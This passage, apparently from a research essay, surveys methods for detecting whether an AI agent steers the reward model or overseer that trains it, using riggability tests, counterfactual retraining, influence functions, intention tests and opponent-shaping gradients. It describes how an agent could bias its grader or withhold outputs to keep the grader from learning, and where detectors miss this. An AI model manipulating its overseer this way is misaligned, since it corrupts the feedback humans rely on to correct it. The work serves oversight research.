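Armstrong and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reward learning on a four-by-three grid. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. Money to the north is worth 10 under R_B, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 under R_D. The agent loses 0.1 reward each turn. An agent that asks neither parent gives the two reward functions equal probability. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treats her answer as correct. The researchers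 trained both agents 1,000 times for each prior using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the total reward to expect from each action in each state.

| Prior | What the standard agent learns to do | Standard agent's value by its own reckoning | Standard agent's value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
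| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say banker, the standard agent still makes a detour to hear her say it, because only her answer can make the money worth the full 10. The detour is certain to lower its reward by 0.4, whichever reward function is used. When both parents are certain to say doctor, the agent avoids them so that the money keeps its nominal half value. When their answers are independent, it asks the father because he is closer, and it follows the wrong advice by the mother's standard whenever they disagree. If the parents always agree, the counterfactual agent behaves identically to the standard one and also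 asks the father, since his answer reveals the mother's.

These results illustrate the definitions but don't measure how often trained models behave this way. They also depend on the choice of default policy. If the default were to visit the father, his answer would be correct, and the standard agent's 5.2 in the third row would be entirely genuine.

A more practical difficulty is working out what the default policy would have led to. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent can learn to estimate this if the mechanisms that shape the reward function are stable and work the same way in the real and hypothetical worlds. They also warn that the agent may ignore a real correction if the default policy would not have prompted it. This is a serious problem for an online reward model, because the agent might ignore corrections for errors that only its new outputs exposed.

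An uninfluenceable process is not necessarily good, either. *Reward function learning* points out that "learn what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable, and so is a process that never learns anything. A commenter on the 2020 paper described an agent whose reward function is fixed from the start as the amount its teacher smiles. The agent can't influence which function it learns, but it has an incentive to drug the teacher to make them smile more.

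### Testing an overseer for riggability

Armstrong and colleagues' definition suggests a way to test for steering without knowing the agent's intentions. Testers would save a copy of the overseer, let the overseer learn from one policy's outputs, and use the updated overseer to score a fixed set of answers. They would then repeat this from the same saved copy with a different policy. If the average scores over many repetitions differ by more than chance would explain, the expected learned reward depends on the policy. One such pair of policies would show that the process is riggable, but testers would have to rule out every pair to show that it is unriggable.

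Almost any real overseer would fail a pass-or-fail test for rigging. The 2020 paper concludes that a process is almost certainly riggable if humans can modify it while it runs, and *Reward function learning* makes a similar claim about human feedback in general. One reason, argued in the discussion beneath that essay, is that people form new preferences when someone asks about their existing ones. A small change to an agent's abilities can also make a process influenceable. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a forum bot earns reward for admitting users who know a secret password. The process is uninfluenceable while the bot can only check passwords or ask for them. Once the bot can write its own messages to users, it can give them the password while supposedly asking for it. Because a pass-or-fail test would be of little use, *Reward function learning* calls for ways to quantify rigging,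 since a little of it may be worth accepting for other benefits.

The larger obstacle is that whether a process is riggable depends on the prior. Suppose both parents would say doctor, and testers compare a child who asks them with one who does not. The child who asks learns R_D, and the other stays undecided. If the child already knew what the parents would say, the process is riggable, and not asking is a way to avoid the less generous reward function. If the child thought it equally likely that both would say banker, the same process is uninfluenceable, and asking is only a way to learn the truth. The testers see the same difference in both cases. To tell the cases apart, they would have to average over the answers the parents might have given, weighted by the right probabilities.

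For a reward model, this means knowing how likely the raters were to have each possible set of preferences, and how raters with those preferences would have responded to each output. Testers don't have such a prior for real raters. They can't simply estimate it from feedback either, because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, nobody observes the intended reward function, so the designer has to specify how feedback relates to it. Testers could instead simulate raters, drawing their preferences from a known distribution. The test would then have a definite answer, but it would apply to real raters only as far as the simulation resembled them.

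Part of the definition can be checked without a prior over environments. Under an unriggable process, the reward function that the agent expects to have after its next observation is equal, on average, to the one it has now. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether the beliefs that language models express have the same property. They had a separate model read each chain of reasoning and estimate the probability that the reasoner gave to a claim before and after a stretch of reasoning. They then fitted a line,

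change in belief = β₁ · (initial belief) + β₀ + error,

and took the slope β₁ as the score. If the initial belief does not predict the change, the slope should be about zero. With six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, it was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups that used step-by-step reasoning, so the models tended to become more confident in whatever they already believed. The average slope was 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on contested questions from a debating forum.

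These tests included no second agent trying to change the models' beliefs, so a language-model judge could fail them without being steered. A judge could also pass while an agent was steering it. For example, if the agent's outputs raised all of the judge's beliefs by 0.1, β₀ would rise by 0.1 and the slope would not change. A test for rigging would have to measure both the average change and the slope, and compare them across different agents' outputs.

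## The second view: measure what the model's outputs changed in the overseer

Under the second view, developers train the overseer again without the agent's outputs and measure how the two versions differ. This estimates how far the overseer has moved, which a causal diagram can't do, although it can show that the agent would gain by changing the overseer. The comparison also doesn't require a prior over raters, which a test for rigging needs and developers rarely have.

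Retraining captures the outputs' effect on the overseer through every route, including any that a diagram leaves out, and it requires no theory of what the agent is doing. It also measures the size of the effect, such as how much more the overseer now favours a warm answer over a plain one. Developers need to know this whether or not the agent steered, because a grader that has drifted towards flattery grades badly even if the drift was accidental.

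### Retraining the overseer

Counterfactual retraining follows the same steps as the riggability test, except that one of the two overseers is the actual one. The other learns from the same data with the agent's outputs removed or replaced.

Removal and replacement measure different things. In the first section's numerical example, the anticipating agent's output of 1 moved the overseer's weight on a trait from 1 to 3/2.

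| What happens to the anticipating agent's output | Weight after retraining | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Testers remove it | 1 | 1/2 |
| Testers replace it with 1/2, the output of an agent trained only against the original weight | 5/4 | 1/4 |
| Testers replace it with 2/3, the myopic agent's output | 4/3 | 1/6 |

Removing the agent measures its whole influence, while replacing it with a substitute agent measures only its influence in excess of the substitute's. The result of replacement therefore depends on which substitute is used, even when choosing between two that do not steer.

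With a real reward model, removal is simpler because it requires no new labels. But it leaves the overseer with less data, and less recent data, so some of the difference would reflect ordinary teaching rather than steering. Replacement keeps the amount of data the same, but it requires an agent that doesn't steer, such as one trained against a saved copy of the reward model, and the same raters have to judge that agent's outputs.

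Testers then have to choose which behaviour of the overseer to compare. The average gap in score between warm and plain versions of the same answers is a better measure than raw scores or parameters. Reward models are usually fitted using only the difference between two replies' scores, so all the scores for a prompt can rise together without changing any preference. Two networks with different parameters can also give the same grades. Testers would want many measures like the score gap, because language models can pick up traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits.

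The next choice is how many times to retrain. Starting weights and batch selection are random, so two training runs on identical data usually produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore recommend comparing the whole range of models that each dataset tends to produce. Removing an example can change that range without changing its average much. In one of their small regression tasks, removing one point shifted the average prediction modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run.

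A rough calculation shows how many runs a test might need. If an overseer's score gap varies between runs with standard deviation s, and testers train k overseers on each dataset, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/k). An effect as large as s is therefore two standard errors from zero with 8 overseers per dataset, while an effect a tenth as large needs 800 per dataset to reach the same threshold.

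Testers can reduce the noise by pairing runs that share the same starting weights and data order. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a paired experiment that removed 50 examples one at a time, with 50 seeds, and took 2,550 training runs on a dataset of just 1,024 short texts. A test for steering can take far fewer runs, because it removes all the agent's outputs at once and so needs only two runs per seed. Removing them together is also likely to have a larger effect.

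### What happens after the change

In a continuing loop, changing the overseer also changes the agent it trains, and therefore the agent's later outputs. Testers can hold those later outputs fixed, or let the agent train against the altered overseer and produce new ones. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) calls the first option replay and proves that the two can give answers with opposite signs. For example, an early lesson can look harmful when judged on the data that actually followed, even though it led the learner to collect better data.

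Rege also proves that testers cannot always answer the second question from records of a training run. Even if they knew how the learner would respond to every possible sequence of data, they might not know which sequence a changed learner would have encountered. Developers who control both the agent and a reward model can rerun the loop to find out, but they cannot rerun past interactions with human users. The gap between the two answers is small when the learning rate is low and the learner never comes close to ruling out any of its options.

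Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, studied a similar problem in agents trained by reinforcement learning. They split a training sample's influence into its effect on later updates and its effect on which data the agent collects later. In a simulated moon landing, some samples that looked harmful within their own round of training helped over more rounds. On two simulated walking tasks, they compared influence estimates with the results of actual retraining. Including the effect on later data raised the rank correlation only from 0.191 to 0.192 on one task and left it at 0.218 on the other.

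These figures cover only two rounds of training with a fixed reward. In a long loop with a learning overseer, the effect on later data could be much larger. Replay is probably the better first test of steering because it isolates how a given set of outputs changed the overseer. Rerunning the loop would then show whether that change grew or faded.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

An influence function estimates the result of removing a training example from a single trained model. The derivation starts by giving the example slightly more or less weight. Let L(z, θ) be the overseer's loss on example z when its parameters are θ, and let θ\* be the parameters that minimise the average loss over n examples. Adding a weight ε to one example z gives new parameters:

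θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε to −1/n removes the example. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ\*) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*),

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Now let f(θ) be the behaviour of interest, such as the overseer's score gap between warm and plain answers. Multiplying by −1/n and applying the chain rule gives the estimated effect of removal:

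f without z − f with z ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*).

The formula has three factors:

- ∇L(z, θ\*) is the direction in which the overseer's parameters would move if training stopped trying to fit this example.
- H⁻¹ converts that direction into an actual shift. The shift is large where the rest of the data hardly constrain the parameters, and small where they fix them firmly.
- ∇f(θ\*) measures how much the chosen behaviour responds to a shift in each parameter.

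A positive result means that removing the example would raise f, so the example had been holding it down.

For a reward model, each example is a comparison in which a rater preferred one answer, a, to another, b. The loss is −log p, where p = σ(R(a) − R(b)) is the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice. Its gradient is −(1 − p)(∇R(a) − ∇R(b)). Summing over the set S of comparisons that contain the agent's outputs, and reversing the sign to show what they added, gives

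contribution of S to f ≈ (1/n) Σ (1 − p) ∇f(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∇R(a) − ∇R(b)), over all comparisons in S.

If f is the gap between warm and plain answers, a comparison scores highly when learning to prefer a to b also makes the model prefer warm answers to plain ones. The sum of these scores estimates the effect of removing the comparisons. To estimate the effect of replacing them, testers would compute the same sum for the substitute comparisons and subtract it.

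The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum where H is invertible, but large networks rarely reach one. Researchers usually replace H with the related Gauss-Newton matrix and add a small constant to its diagonal (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). The result is always invertible, but calculating the inverse exactly would take far too much computation for a large model, so practical methods approximate it.

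Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer some reassurance that influence functions can be useful despite their unrealistic assumptions. They compare the influence function with a more laborious method, which follows the effect of changing one example's weight through every training step. They prove that, under weaker conditions than usual, the laborious method's results approach the influence function's as training continues, except for shifts in directions that do not affect the loss. In a test on a small regression network, the correlation between the two methods' results reached about 90% late in training.

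### Influence functions on reward models

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the formula to reward models built on Llama-3-8B, each trained on 15,000 comparisons of how helpful two replies were. They switched 6.56% of the labels in one dataset to favour longer replies, and 4.17% in another to favour more sycophantic ones. They then tried to find the altered comparisons, using the reward model's loss on a small trusted set as their measure of behaviour. The preferred replies in that set were helpful and concise, or helpful and free of flattery.

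A randomly chosen altered comparison had a worse influence score than a randomly chosen unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50%, and other statistical detectors reached about 60%. At the same false-alarm rate, the method also detected more altered comparisons than GPT-4o. In the original dataset, with no labels switched, human annotators judged 47 of the 100 worst-scoring comparisons to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

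The trusted set had to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took it from a different dataset, the figure for length fell from 80% to 62%. But a set of only 50 comparisons was large enough. Calculating the scores was also practical, taking about 11 hours for 100,000 comparisons, with nearly all of that time spent computing and compressing the gradients.

Other researchers use influence scores to improve preference data. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) describes training stronger reward models after filtering out noisy comparisons. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) adapts the formula to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

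Steering is harder to find than bad labels, because an agent could steer its overseer with comparisons that every rater labels correctly. In online RLHF the agent writes both answers, so it could shift the reward model towards warmth by making its warm answers better than its plain ones. The influence formula should still measure this effect, because it depends on what the overseer learns from a comparison, not on whether the label is right. Min and colleagues did not test whether it does.

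### Do the scores find what caused the behaviour?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence scores against retraining. They removed from a training corpus every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern or a pair of names that together state a fact. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on what remained, and kept the test questions that only the first model got right. Then they looked for the removed sentences among those with the highest influence scores for these questions. The models were GPT-2-type and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

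Some of the removed sentences mattered a great deal. When the largest model was retrained without sentences containing words like "anymore" and "ever", which normally need a negative or a question, its accuracy on such words fell from 86% to 54%, close to guessing. The influence scores found some kinds of removed sentences better than others. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences were of that kind. The figure was at most 51% for two other patterns, 30% for reflexives such as "himself", and 35% for facts.

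The three approximations that Sindlinger and colleagues tested all keep compressed gradients but treat the Hessian differently. GradSim, which leaves it out, did worst. K-FAC, which models it most closely, did best on grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts. An ordinary keyword search found the right sentences for reflexives every time. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *DATE-LM* that no attribution method was best at every task and that simple methods, such as a language-model classifier, sometimes matched them. Simple methods are therefore also worth trying when looking for steering.

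Low recovery was not always a failure, because many of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the property, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". The averages were more encouraging than the top-ten lists. In most cases, the removed sentences had a higher average score than the rest of the corpus. This comparison is closer to what a test for steering needs, since such a test concerns the agent's outputs as a group. However, a higher average does not show that the scores predict the size of the effect, and the researchers trained each model with only one random seed.

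### Which effect the score estimates

Methods for scoring influence often disagree, and bad approximations are only part of the reason. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, point out that any influence score depends on the behaviour being measured, the change to the training data, and the training that follows. They trained a simple classifier on pictures of clothing, for which they could calculate many of these effects exactly. Ranking examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight, even with no approximation error. The effect of one training step was almost uncorrelated with the effect of refitting the whole model.

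The last result matters for overseers that are trained online. The influence function assumes that the overseer settles into a new minimum, which is roughly true of a reward model that developers refit to all their data. It is a poor assumption for a reward model that takes a few training steps after each batch, as in the online method of Asghari and colleagues. For that kind of overseer, testers should use a method that follows the actual updates.

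In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that changing the weight of training examples and changing their content had very different effects. They studied whether four language models with one to seven billion parameters would decline to answer unanswerable questions. For each model, they used influence functions to select the 2.5% of training examples that should most encourage this behaviour and the 2.5% that should most discourage it. Retraining the model after deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction.

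The researchers also kept the questions in the selected examples but rewrote the responses, so that they declined to answer in some runs and answered in others. Rewriting these examples changed the models' behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. The researchers had therefore used the influence scores to find examples that mattered, even though the scores failed to predict the effect of reweighting, which they are meant to estimate.

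This is a reason to be careful about replacing outputs when testing overseers. If testers replace one agent's outputs with another's and the overseer changes a lot, the replacements may have caused much of the change. Training a third overseer on neither set of outputs would help separate the effects of the originals from those of the replacements.

### Effects spread over many outputs

An agent that steers would probably do so through many outputs, each with a small effect, which is a hard case for influence scores. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught the model each fact. They then measured what share of those documents each method ranked at the top. When the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, the share fell from about 90% to less than 10% for a method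 called TRAK, and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the factor 1 − p, which also appears in the reward-model formula above. When a model has learned something well, p is close to 1, so the score is almost zero. They removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. They worked with text, but the same change is easy to make for a reward model. The new scores would not estimate the effect of removing a single comparison, since removing one well-learned comparison among many changes little. But removing more of them lowers p and makes each remaining one matter more, which the sum of the original scores does not account for.

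Adding up influence-function estimates for single outputs can greatly underestimate the effect of removing them all. Suppose an overseer sets its weight on a trait to the trait's average value in the examples it has seen, which minimises squared error. It has seen 100 older examples with a value of 0 and 100 of the agent's outputs with a value of 1, so its weight is 1/2. The influence function estimates that removing one of the agent's outputs would lower the weight by 1/400, so removing all 100 should lower it by 1/4. Removing them actually lowers it by 1/2, to 0. If the agent had supplied 90% of the examples, the estimate would be only a tenth of the true effect. An online overseer may get most of its data from the agent, so this method could miss much of the agent's influence.

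Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of examples in a group, to capture how similarly the two affect the behaviour. With N training examples, their estimate of the effect of removing a group is

(1/N) ∇fᵀu + (1/2N²) uᵀH_f u,

where u is the sum of H⁻¹∇L over the group and H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of f. Across six combinations of dataset and model, the largest of which was a small image network, this tracked actual retraining much better than simple addition did.

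The correction would not help in the averaging example, where the behaviour is the weight itself. H_f is therefore zero, and the error is in the predicted shift of the weight. Heo and colleagues mention an earlier method that corrects the predicted shift, but it performs worse on non-linear models, which include almost all reward models.

*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also warns that a total can hide differences within a group. If half of an agent's outputs made the overseer favour warm answers and the other half made it favour plain ones, the sum might be close to zero. Testers could split the outputs by topic or date and look at each part separately.

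Influence scores, like retraining, are sensitive to random details of training. *f-INE* (2025) reports that three common methods gave inconsistent scores when the training data came in a different order. In one comparison, the first example of a class scored highly when it came early in training and much lower when it came later. For an online overseer, the order of the agent's outputs is part of what happened, so testers should keep that order fixed and vary only the other sources of randomness.

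Given these problems, influence functions seem better suited to searching than to measuring. Developers can use them to choose which of a million comparisons to examine first. To measure the size of the effect, developers should retrain the overseer on the whole set with and without the agent's outputs. Reward models are often small enough to make this practical, and the combined effect of the agent's outputs is easier to distinguish from noise than the effect of a single output.

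### From a large effect to steering

The main objection to this view is that a large effect is not necessarily steering, and even a perfect measurement would not answer this objection. Good teaching material also has a large effect on a learner. No threshold on the size of the effect can separate steering from other influence. In the numerical example, if each unit of the trait moved the overseer's weight by 0.8 instead of 0.5, the myopic agent would settle on an output of 5/6 and move the weight by 2/3. The myopic agent does not steer, but it would move the weight further than the anticipating agent moved the original overseer's.

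Replacement comes closer to an answer because it subtracts the effect an agent that doesn't steer would have had. But two agents can differ for many reasons, including the random seed, and the remaining effect would include all of these differences. Developers could train several comparison agents and check whether the suspected agent's effect falls outside the range of theirs. An effect well outside that range would be a good reason to investigate, but the cause could still be an accidental quirk of the suspected agent's training.

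The reply is that steering is a kind of influence, so an agent has not steered its overseer if the overseer ends up the same as it would have been anyway. This holds even if the agent had every incentive to change the overseer and produced outputs suited to doing so. A careful null result can therefore clear an agent of having steered on the behaviours that the testers measured.

However, the null result has to come from replacing the agent's output rather than removing it, because an agent can also steer by keeping its overseer from learning. Suppose an agent supplied none of the trait because a higher weight would have lowered its later reward. The overseer's weight would stay at 1, and removing the agent's output would change nothing. Replacing that output with the myopic agent's would raise the weight to 4/3 and reveal the effect.

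## The third view: look for behaviour fitted to the overseer's next update

Under the third view, influence counts as steering only if the agent's behaviour depends on how the overseer learns, so that the agent would behave differently if its outputs could no longer change the overseer. A replacement test can show that an agent's outputs changed its overseer more than another agent's would have, but not why the agent produced them.

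This view separates steering from teaching without setting a threshold on the size of the effect. If an agent would have written the same clear proofs for a grader that had stopped learning, it has only taught its grader, however much the grader changed. But an agent is steering if it adds a confident summary to every proof because graders who see enough such summaries come to reward them, even if its own grader has barely changed.

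### The reason for a policy

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that fits this view. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for it. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if the money were guaranteed. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still have started the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway.

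To state this formally, let π be the agent's actual policy, π̂ an alternative it could have followed, and Y one or more variables in its environment. The agent intends its effect on Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y held at the values π would have given it],

and no smaller set of variables meets the condition. The second requirement excludes side effects such as Alice's car. The full definition can also hold Y fixed in some circumstances and not others, because an agent may intend an outcome only where its action makes a difference.

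In the numerical example, the anticipating agent earns 1/2. If the weight were held at 3/2, it would earn more, 9/16, with an output of 3/4, so it intended to raise the weight. The myopic agent earns 4/9, and every other output would earn less if the weight were held at 4/3, so it did not intend the change. These conclusions depend on which alternatives the tester allows. If the anticipating agent's only alternative were to supply nothing, that alternative would earn 0 even with the weight held at 3/2, so the higher weight would no longer count as intended.

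Intention depends on the policy an agent actually follows, while a control incentive depends on what an optimal policy would gain from controlling a variable. Both agents in the example therefore face the same control incentive. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the causal diagram has a path from its decision through that outcome to its utility, and the same test applies to control incentives.

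Outsiders rarely know a trained model's utility or how it represents the world, so the paper adds a behavioural version, in which the tester fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. The two versions agree if the agent adapts optimally to every such change and gives up its alternative only when doing so strictly increases its utility. The researchers tested GPT-4 this way. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention.

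Another case was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that this claim may have led GPT-4 to recognise what the text was, or may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. The test could therefore be misread as showing that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. A test for steering could go wrong in the same way if the tester merely told a language model that its grader had stopped learning, because the model might also infer that someone was testing it.

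Developers can avoid this problem by actually freezing the overseer and letting the agent continue to train. They have to freeze it in the state that the agent's outputs produced, because freezing it at its original weight of 1 would move both agents in the example to x = 1/2, and the myopic agent would wrongly appear to have been steering.

### Anticipating one update

A freezing test shows whether the agent's behaviour depends on the overseer's learning. Research on opponent shaping adds the direction in which a steering agent would change its behaviour.

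Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, studied two agents that learn at the same time. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be their parameters, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards, each of which depends on both sets of parameters. An ordinary learner treats the other agent as fixed and follows the gradient ∇₁V₁, the derivative of its own reward with respect to its own parameters. An agent that uses the paper's method, LOLA, maximises the reward it would get after the other agent has taken one learning step:

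V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here η is the size of the other agent's step. If the step is small, this reward is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

The first agent's parameters affect Δθ₂, because the second agent learns from what the first one does. Differentiating through Δθ₂ gives the LOLA gradient:

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the direct gradient, and the second is the shaping term. The shaping term multiplies two factors:

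- ∇₂V₁ is how much the agent's reward would change if the other agent's parameters moved.
- ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how much the other agent's next learning step would change if the agent's own parameters moved.

For a reward model, V₂ is the negative training loss, and the shaping term is then closely related to the influence function. If the behaviour of interest is the agent's later reward, a one-step influence calculation estimates how much the agent's outputs raised that reward, and the shaping term gives the change in the agent's parameters that would raise it further.

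In the numerical example, the weight after the update is w′ = 1 + 0.5x and the reward is w′x − x². An extra unit of weight adds x to the reward, and an extra unit of output adds 0.5 to the weight, so the shaping term is 0.5x. The direct gradient is w′ − 2x. This calculation is exact, whereas the approximation above computes the direct gradient using the weight before the update.

| Output, x | Direct gradient | Shaping term | Sum |
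|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

At x = 2/3 the direct gradient is 0, so the myopic agent stops there. The shaping term is still 1/3, so the anticipating agent keeps increasing its output until x = 1, where the two terms cancel. At that point a slightly smaller output would earn more if the weight stayed fixed, but the agent gives up that gain to keep the weight high.

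The shaping term can greatly change what agents learn. Foerster and colleagues tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains in any one round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the −2 for constant defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to the −1 for constant cooperation, and usually settled on tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. When a LOLA agent faced an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the learner earned −1.54, which was still better than the −1.98 that ordinary learners averaged against each other.

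### Using the shaping term as a detector

Opponent-shaping researchers add the shaping term to an agent's updates. A tester could instead take an agent of unknown type and check whether its updates already look as if they contain the term. No published study appears to have tried this, so it is only a proposal. The test would have four steps:

1. Save copies of the agent and the overseer, and record how the agent's parameters change over a stretch of training.
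2. Compute the direct gradient and the shaping term from the saved copies.
3. Fit the equation: observed change = a × direct gradient + b × shaping term + remainder.
4. Repeat this with agents trained against a frozen overseer, to see how large b can become by chance.

In the numerical example, b would be 0 for the myopic agent and equal to a for the anticipating one. If a real agent's b were far higher than that of the comparison agents, this would suggest that training is rewarding the agent for its effect on the overseer.

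The test is whether the agent follows the shaping term. The term's size alone is not evidence, since it is 1/3 even for a myopic agent at rest. It can be hard to tell whether the agent follows the term when the direct gradient points the same way. At x = 1/2 the two are equal, so an anticipating agent's update is identical to that of a myopic agent with twice the learning rate. The test is most informative where the direct gradient is close to zero or opposes the shaping term. With millions of parameters, the two will rarely line up exactly, but the estimates of both will be noisy.

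Developers also need to examine a long enough stretch of training. The standard RLHF update formula has no shaping term, so they would learn little from a single update that they could not learn from their own code. The term could enter in less obvious ways, for example if the agent's reward adds up grades from many rounds, or if developers keep whichever version of the agent scores best after the overseer has been retrained.

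An agent that has finished training makes no updates to examine, but testers could still compute its direct gradient. If this is far from zero, as it is for the anticipating agent at x = 1, immediate reward alone doesn't explain why the agent ended up there. The cause might be steering, a penalty in the training objective, or training that ended too soon. Testers could calibrate the method on agents deliberately trained to shape others, such as those in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025).

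### What the calculation requires

The shaping term is correct only if the tester knows how the overseer learns. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA assumes the other party is an ordinary gradient learner and assumes a learning rate that may be wrong. The tester also needs the other party's parameters, or a good estimate of them. Foerster and colleagues compared these two conditions in a game where two agents do best if each collects only coins of its own colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour when they could read each other's parameters, compared with about 60% when they had to infer them from behaviour. Developers who test their own reward model have its parameters and training code, but they have no equivalent for human raters.

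The shaping term needs only the product of the matrix of second derivatives, ∇₁∇₂V₂, with one vector. Standard software can compute this product without building the full matrix. That matrix would be far too large to store, because it has an entry for every pair of parameters in the two networks. For a language model, the calculation also has to average over sampled answers, which adds noise.

The one-step horizon is a more serious limit. In Oberman's model of an AI adviser, a message that builds reliance lowers approval at first and brings a net gain only in longer sessions. The one-step term would miss this kind of steering. Three later methods each relax some of these requirements.

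**Products of advantages.** Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, remove the second derivatives. They assume that the other party learns to maximise its own return, and that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the return it expects from that action). The agent then needs only advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the average action in the same situation. In place of its own advantage at step t, A¹ₜ, the agent uses

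A¹ₜ + βγ · (Σ γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ, over earlier steps k) · A²ₜ,

where A² is the other party's advantage and γ is a discount factor that gives less weight to distant steps. If the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, the added term reinforces actions that are good for the other party. If it has gone badly, the term reinforces actions that are bad for the other party. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's shaping term also reduces to products of the two parties' advantages, given a condition on how the policies are parametrised.

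These quantities are much easier to compute, but the assumptions suit some overseers better than others. A user who decides what to watch may well act on expected returns, but a reward model that developers fit to comparisons does not choose actions, so it has no obvious advantage to put in the formula. The added term also vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, where neither party could gain by changing its policy alone, so it could not reveal steering by an agent that had settled at one. With several overseers, the formula has one added term for each. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) used this version in a simulation of companies and investors.

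**Learning as part of the environment.** The method in *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) does not need the other party's parameters or update rule. One long episode contains many rounds of play, and the other party updates after each round. The agent remembers the earlier rounds and learns by trial and error to maximise its reward over the whole episode, so its horizon covers many updates. The method uses no second derivatives, and an improved version of LOLA is a special case of it.

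Learners usually update on batches. In a batch of B outputs, each output contributes only about 1/B of the update, but the updated learner affects later rewards across the whole batch. Meulemans and colleagues therefore credit each output with the later rewards of the entire batch. Otherwise, the signal for shaping would weaken as batches grew.

The same arithmetic applies to online RLHF. Suppose the overseer in the numerical example learns from the average of 64 outputs and then grades them. The policy-gradient formula treats the overseer as fixed, but the grades already reflect the update. A program that credits each output only with its own grade would include 1/64 of the shaping term in its gradient estimate, or all of it if the batch had one output. Large batches therefore weaken the pressure to steer within a round but do not eliminate it.

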